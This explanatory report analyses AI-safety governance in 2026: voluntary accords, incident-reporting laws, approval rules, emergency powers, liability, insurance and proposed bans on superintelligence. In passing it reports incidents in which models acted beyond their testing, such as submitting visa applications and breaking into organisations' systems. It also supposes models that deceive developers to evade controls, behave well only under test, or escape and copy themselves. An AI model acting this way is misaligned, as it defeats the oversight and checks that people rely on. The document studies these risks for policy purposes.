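On 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The accord covers SpaceX because of Musk's AI business, xAI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, not only systems that surpass humans, and he ordered federal agencies to use it.

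*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control. Under the accord, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they follow human intentions, during both training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. Its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

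Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its purposes was to prevent "overregulation", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). But its first action, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, was to tell AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026).

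The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. They also commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

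In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation that went well beyond the accord, including limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. The next official step was more modest, with the task force and the six companies agreeing on 3 December to set dates for promises that had none. By 31 December, each company is to set up its internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

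| Step in 2026 | Does it bind the companies? |
|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | No. It gives instructions to federal agencies, and companies may choose whether to take part |
| Export restrictions on two Anthropic models, 12 to 30 June | Yes, while they lasted |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | No. It is a request from employees |
| White House accord, 29 September | No |
| Instruction to report rogue behaviour, October | Not through any new law or rule |
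| Deadlines agreed on 3 December | No |

A voluntary promise can still change what a company does. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective if the government and others work with the industry. After June, companies also know that officials can take a model off the market, which gives them a reason to keep their promises. But the government has much more freedom than it would under a law with published tests. Companies can't be sure what would lead to another restriction, and officials might not impose one on a company they liked.

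### The declarations of November

Several leaders outside the United States tried to reach international agreements that autumn. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

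The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had joined the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they evidently did not oppose all voluntary promises. It matters more that the two governments did not sign, because the leading models come from American and Chinese companies. An agreement without these two main rivals cannot solve the problem in the payoff table, since neither has promised the other anything.

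On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham plans to pursue it when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives the proposal an advantage over the Paris Call, but neither country has agreed to the compact. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

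### Evidence, public opinion or company interests?

The timing of the American shift fits the evidence fairly well. The June order came after models that could exploit software flaws, and the accord's language about hacking followed a series of disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The October instruction followed a specific incident. Solender notes that the two parties in Congress now cooperate most often during crises, and the hacking of a company is much more like a crisis than a forecast of harm is.

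But this evidence was mostly about hacking, not extinction. Trump signed the accord two weeks after dismissing the idea that AI would destroy humanity, and there is no sign that he had changed his mind. Officials who worry about break-ins can support monitoring and audits without accepting any argument about low-probability catastrophes. This makes agreement easier, but it also means support could weaken if the break-ins stopped while the larger danger remained.

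Public opinion explains less of the timing. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Most people favoured rules a year before the June order, when the administration was still resisting them. The November elections may have made politicians pay more attention to this view, though the House left for its recess without passing anything.

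Company interests best explain why the measures were voluntary. The six companies accepted audits they would arrange themselves, and the accord did not limit what they could build. Company interests explain *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's request for binding limits less well. A coordinated slowdown would reduce the growth that the leading companies' investors expect, even if it also preserved those companies' advantage. A company can also believe in a danger and profit from how others respond to it, so benefiting from a rule does not make its warning insincere.

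These influences are hard to separate because they all pointed towards the same mild measures. They would conflict if an auditor found a serious fault shortly before a company planned to release a profitable model. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the fault, but the accord does not give any official a new power to delay the release.

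## Which rules can be written in advance, and how does each cope with ignorance?

A company can break its promises under the White House accord without breaking the law. Legislators can choose among several kinds of binding rules, each of which depends on a different prediction. A law requiring companies to report accidents can work even if nobody knows what the accidents will be. A law requiring a safeguard once a model gains a dangerous ability works only if somebody has named the ability, and a ban on superintelligence needs to define superintelligence.

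As of early December 2026, the European Union and three American states have laws aimed at the worst risks from frontier models. Congress has passed none, though it has bills, outlines and leaked drafts. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Disclosure and incident reports

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

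SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Each large company writes its own framework, and the state can fine the company for not following it. The legislature therefore needed to know very little about future models. The drawback is that a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less. The fines are also small, since the maximum of $1 million per violation is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

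New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counts three states with such laws.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require the company to restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply.

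CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills with the EU's rules, finds that the broad outlines may be converging but governments still disagree about key definitions. One example is the definition of an incident. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations in 2026, so the break-ins would probably not have qualified on that ground. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

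FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, did not require actual harm for an incident, but its definition left out deception. The draft also dropped the states' condition that the deaths or damage in a catastrophe must come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to kill 60 people in 60 separate poisonings, the deaths could count towards the federal threshold but not the Californian one.

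Even a carefully drafted definition can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later a reportable incident still had no agreed definition (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to some of SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can make them. In the EU, the Commission can itself amend the compute threshold. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

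A reporting law will have produced some needless paperwork if the danger turns out to be small, and a legislature can repeal it. If the danger turns out to be large, the reports may provide a warning but will not themselves stop a model. Companies object that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. One answer is to give the regulator the full report and the public a shorter one.

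### Safeguards that depend on what a model can do

An if-then commitment specifies in advance which safeguards a developer must adopt if a model shows a particular ability. Under a policy that Anthropic first published in 2023, the company must meet stricter standards of security and misuse prevention if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. Anthropic first applied those standards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, though it had not established that it had.

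People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree on such a rule. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever help a terrorist expects the rule never to require safeguards, and so to cost nothing, while someone who thinks a model will be able to do so next year expects the rule to require them then.

Suppose that safeguards cost 100, testing costs 5, and there is a 30% chance that a model will gain the dangerous ability. Requiring the safeguards from the start costs 100. Requiring them only if a test finds the ability costs at most

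5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35

on average. But if the test misses the ability one time in five, there is a 6% chance of a dangerous model with no safeguards:

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

The conditional rule saves at least 65, so it is certain to be cheaper only if the harm from an unprotected model is less than 65 ÷ 0.06, or about 1,080. That is about eleven times the cost of the safeguards, and a catastrophe could easily do more harm than that.

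One remedy is to set the trigger below the level of real danger. Suppose an earlier warning sign appears in half of all cases, and relying on it reduces the chance of a miss to one in fifty. The rule now costs 55, but it remains the better choice until the harm reaches 7,500. Anthropic followed similar reasoning with Claude Opus 4 when it added the safeguards without waiting for proof.

The main objection is that somebody has to name the dangerous abilities in advance, and a rule about biological weapons does not cover a danger nobody has thought of. A company that writes its own conditions can also change them. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

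California's law makes large developers publish their thresholds and explain any major change, so it partly enforces these promises without setting their content. ARI wants the law to go further. In its principles for frontier AI, it calls for developers to test models before public release and add adequate safeguards if they find dangerous capabilities. Government would have final authority over the standards. A regulator could then add new capabilities to the list as researchers discovered them, which would be much faster than passing another law.

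### Approval before release

Under an approval rule, a company may not release a model until somebody has agreed that it is safe enough. An example is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, and developers of advanced models would have to take part before using their models commercially.

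Hawley and Blumenthal did not need to list every danger, because the department would investigate them. But the department would need reliable tests and a standard for passing them. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objects to the breadth of the department's task, which includes collecting data on threats to civil liberties, competition and jobs as well as on loss of control. The department's programme would also have to recommend how to deal with the possible arrival of superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation.

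A simple example shows why testing alone cannot settle what to approve. Suppose that one new model in 100 is capable of causing a catastrophe. A test detects 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it will flag an average of 0.9 dangerous ones and 4.95 safe ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4.95) ≈ 15%

If a regulator blocks every flagged model, it will be wrong about 85% of the time. But if it must first prove that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it will block none of them, even though a 15% chance of catastrophe is far above any limit that safety regulators accept. For rare and severe dangers, the standard of proof can therefore matter more than the quality of the test. A law could address this by letting the regulator act when the risk is above a set level, rather than only when catastrophe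 is likely.

An approval rule also depends on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this problem in comments on a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Such a rule would become weaker as the number of new models grew. Removing the deadline would solve that problem, but an understaffed agency could then delay a harmless model indefinitely.

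In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI recommends that government carry out the first evaluations because no independent market for them exists yet. It would let private assessors gradually take over if such a market develops, but only with government approval. Companies might prefer to choose their own assessors, who could compete on price and speed, but also by examining companies less closely.

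### The federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored it in July, and it replaced the nearly 300-page Great American AI Act. The sponsors revised it in November, but the July text shows how a law can leave many of its details for later.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would write most of the rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists three sets, each with a 180-day deadline: minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, standards for licensing private evaluators, and criteria for deciding when a company has substantially modified a model. The minimum requirements would close the gap in California's law that rewards companies for promising little. Companies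 could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

All frontier developers would have to report new models and critical safety incidents, including any loss of control, even if no one is hurt. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that large developers would also need a third party to certify that they followed their chosen framework. Only very large developers would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety practices were good enough. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or deployment.

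Leaving so much to the under secretary would allow the rules to change without another vote in Congress, but the law's strength would depend on an official whom nobody has yet appointed. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text creates the position in a single line of its definitions. Some companies object instead to the amount of oversight. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft.

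The July text would also override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that Obernolte and Trahan had dropped the earlier draft's protections for employees who report dangers. An employee who sends a confidential report to the under secretary could still lose their job.

On 19 November Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice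 on the text.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the third proposal, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December. His office described it as a way to ensure oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development, according to Targeted News Service. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas, and argued that the law should require this of all of them. A monitor inside a company could see models that the company never releases, which a rule requiring approval at release would miss.

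| | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act, November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | A new under secretary of commerce | Federal law, designed to adapt as the technology changes |
| Who checks | Third parties for large developers, licensed evaluators for the largest | Reviewers from outside the company |
| Who can stop a model | The secretary of commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | The government, if the danger is serious and immediate |
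| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | States may go further |
| Timing | Main rules due 180 days after enactment | Bill still being written on 19 November |

If the next Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, its main rules would be due by 28 August, and companies would then need time to comply.

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating an AI safety bill with his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would have required companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block models it judged unsafe, though companies could have challenged those decisions in court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by the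 end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

### Emergency powers and Anthropic's draft

Both House proposals include a power to stop a model, but only in an emergency. A July bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) does too, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down. Legislators do not have to predict what the emergency will be, and the power imposes very little burden if none occurs.

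An emergency power is less suited to a small but persistent risk. A 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years is roughly 1 in 365,000 on any given day, so officials would struggle to call it imminent. By the time the danger was plain, the model might have copied itself elsewhere or millions of people might have downloaded it. Emergency powers alone would therefore leave most of the risk that forecasters discuss untouched, and a government would need ordinary standards to reduce it.

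In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

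Independent evaluators would examine the company and its models. If they found such a danger, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release. No other federal body could suspend the model.

Critics mocked the threshold because it would apparently allow a model that might kill 49 people. But it resembles the one in California's law, and other laws would still apply to smaller harms. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, raises more serious problems. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicts that they would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.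 The draft would also displace state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. That arrangement would suit AI poorly because its dangers are not yet well understood.

The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from *not* blocking it. In the earlier example with a flawed test, a judge who considered only the harm from blocking would see five or six companies losing money for every dangerous model the test caught.

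Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department had forced it to take two models offline, and ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". A government with that much discretion could punish companies it disliked. Hashim quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

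ARI proposes instead that the government could act first in an emergency that existing standards did not cover, and a court would promptly review its decision. A company would lose some weeks of sales if its model were wrongly blocked, but a model might be impossible to recall if it were wrongly released. Whether the government acts before or after the court's review matters less if the company has to hold back its model until the judge decides.

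Hashim does find that Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including its provisions on security, containment failures and the risks of automating AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Limits on the growth of capabilities

Approval rules and emergency powers deal with one model at a time. Pacing rules would limit how fast the whole field advances, giving researchers and governments more time to respond. Regulators could write them without knowing which model will be dangerous, but they would have to measure progress and judge what speed is safe.

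A limit on training compute would be the simplest version. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the combined effect equals a 50-fold yearly increase in compute. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold increase would take under different limits, using both Epoch AI's estimate and the slower trend from 2012 to 2023.

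| Growth in the largest training runs | If methods improve 10-fold a year | If methods improve 2.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year, as now | 21 months | 32 months |
| 2-fold a year | 28 months | 49 months |
| No growth | 36 months | 83 months |

On the faster estimate, even a freeze on the size of training runs would gain only 15 months. The gain might be larger, because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better methods. It might be smaller if companies moved the compute they saved into those experiments. This is why Lifland and colleagues would regulate how companies divide their compute as well as how much they use for training.

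Automated research makes the safe speed especially hard to choose, because AI systems that improve their successors could make progress much faster than the table assumes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this process could be fully automated in 2027, according to Hashim. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill, would begin by having CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop new models by themselves, as the Office of Rep. Whitesides explains. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, which by then had more than 1,300 signatories.

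Regulators could tighten or loosen a limit on the pace of AI development as they learned more, which is its main advantage over a ban. A slower pace would give people more chances to notice a large danger, but if the danger turned out to be small, they would have received new medicines and other benefits later than necessary. One objection is that a country that slows down alone may be overtaken. Supporters reply that the limit should be international, which would require inspections that no government has yet shown it can carry out.

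### Making companies pay

Under a liability rule, a company may take whatever risks it likes but must pay for the harm it causes. Legislators do not have to know what the dangers are or how to prevent them. The company, which usually knows more, has a financial reason to find out. The damages rise with the harm, so the company pays nothing if the technology is safe.

This works only up to the value of the company. Suppose that a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is

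0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

But the company can never pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

A company that can pay at most $1 billion in damages has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing a risk that costs society $10 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Even if the possible catastrophe were a hundred times worse, the company would have no financial reason to spend more. Its owners have a personal reason to be careful, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too, but they might believe the danger is small or that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

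The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for this missing part of the risk when something smaller goes wrong. In the example, the company escapes $9 billion of the expected loss. Suppose that the same carelessness has a 30% chance of causing a near miss, such as a model that escapes and is caught after doing minor damage. To make the company bear the full cost of its conduct, a court would have to order it to pay

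$9 billion ÷ 0.3 = $30 billion

in punitive damages after each near miss. The company could afford that. If a near miss had only a 5% chance, the sum would be $180 billion, more than the company is worth. The approach therefore needs near misses to be fairly common compared with catastrophes. In the example, their chance has to be at least 9%.

Judges and juries would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The U.S. Constitution limits punitive damages too, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be lawful. If an escaped model did $1 million of damage, a court could normally add about $9 million, not $30 billion. Congress or the states could create a separate fine for dangerous near misses, but they would have to define in advance what counts as one.

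Compulsory insurance would make the company pay before anything went wrong. If the law required $500 billion of cover and an insurer thought there was a 1% chance each year of paying it all, the premium would be at least $5 billion a year. A safer company could negotiate a lower premium, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the company. The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957. Each reactor now has its own cover, and after a severe accident at any reactor, all the operators contribute to a common fund. Together these provide about $16 billion.

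AI companies could set up a similar fund, which would give each of them a reason to watch its rivals. But insurers cannot easily price a disaster that has never happened, and they could go bankrupt too. The nuclear scheme also caps what operators owe, so the public bears any loss above the cap. Insurance could improve behaviour where somebody can pay for the damage, which includes disasters well above the law's threshold of $1 billion, but the amount of cover makes no difference for extinction.

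Existing law already allows injured people to sue, but they may struggle to prove that a developer was careless or that its model caused the harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft that would make such suits easier. The July text of the FRONTIER Act included a much narrower right to sue, limited to death or serious injury from willful misconduct. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, notes that the text also gave licensed evaluators broad immunity for the harms they assess. Immunity might persuade more evaluators to take on the work, but it would also weaken their incentive to do it well, so the regulator would have to deter bad evaluations by withdrawing licences.

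### Banning superintelligence

All of these rules allow companies to keep building more capable systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it.

The argument for a ban is strongest for someone who shares MIRI's view that superintelligence built with methods like today's would probably kill everyone. On that view, reports and insurance would do little, and an approval rule would fail if the system could recognise a test and behave well until its release. Someone who thinks this outcome is much less likely can also support a temporary ban if they think nobody has agreed to take the risk, or that waiting would make the technology much safer. Like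 the strong precautionary principle, a ban puts the burden of proof on the companies.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until Congress had passed safety rules. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

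A permanent ban would stay in force even if later evidence showed that superintelligence could be built safely, unless Congress passed a new law. If superintelligence could have been safe, people would lose whatever cures and wealth it might have brought. The 2025 statement avoids this by specifying when the ban should end. However, scientists might never reach the consensus it requires, and companies could not test the safest designs without building something close to what the ban prohibits.

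A criminal law also has to tell people what they may not do. MeriTalk reports that the bill's definition refers to surpassing human intelligence and to the capacity to overthrow human government. No laboratory can measure whether a system could overthrow a government before it tries, so a developer could build a prohibited system without knowing it, or claim not to have known. Supporters can reply that the pause would stop companies well before they built such a system, and that regulators could enforce this with measurable limits, such as the size of a training run. But such limits would also prohibit some harmless systems.

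A ban is even harder to enforce abroad. An American ban would not bind a Chinese company, so it would lower the risk only if the delay it caused helped researchers make the technology safer, or if it persuaded other governments to adopt similar bans.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, most countries gave up an entire class of weapons, a precedent that supporters of an AI treaty can cite. But the convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. If MIRI is right, even one violation of a ban on superintelligence might end the world, so the people with the strongest reason to want a ban also need the most reliable inspections.

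### The rules compared

Several of these rules can operate together, and one may depend on information from another. For example, a regulator could not control the pace of AI research without reports from the companies that do it. In the table, "law" means a legislature has enacted the rule, even if it has not yet taken effect.

| Rule | What its authors must know first | Who can update it | If the risk is smaller than expected | If the risk is larger than expected | Status in early December 2026 |
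|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Which companies to cover and what they should report | Legislatures, and for some details the European Commission | Needless paperwork | Gives warning but does not stop a model | Law in three states and the EU |
| If-then commitments | Which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them | Companies now, a regulator under ARI's plan | Companies pay mainly for tests | Safeguards start sooner, unless tests miss the ability | Company policy, partly enforceable in California |
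| Approval before release | What a model must do to pass | The regulator | Useful products arrive late | The regulator can refuse, if its tests reveal the danger | Federal proposal |
| Emergency power to block | What counts as an emergency | Congress, with officials or judges applying it | Little cost if officials rarely use it | May come too late | Federal proposals; the EU can already withdraw models |
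| Pacing | How to measure progress and what speed is safe | A regulator or an international body | Benefits arrive late | The limit can be tightened | Proposal |
| Liability | Which harms a company should pay for | Courts and legislatures | The company pays little | The company cannot pay | General law, with proposals for AI |
| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to require | The regulator, with insurers setting the price | Premiums can fall | The cover runs out | Law for nuclear power, an idea for AI |
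| Ban on superintelligence | What superintelligence is and how to detect work on it | The legislature, or all parties to a treaty | Large benefits are lost or delayed | Protects people if every country complies | Federal proposal |
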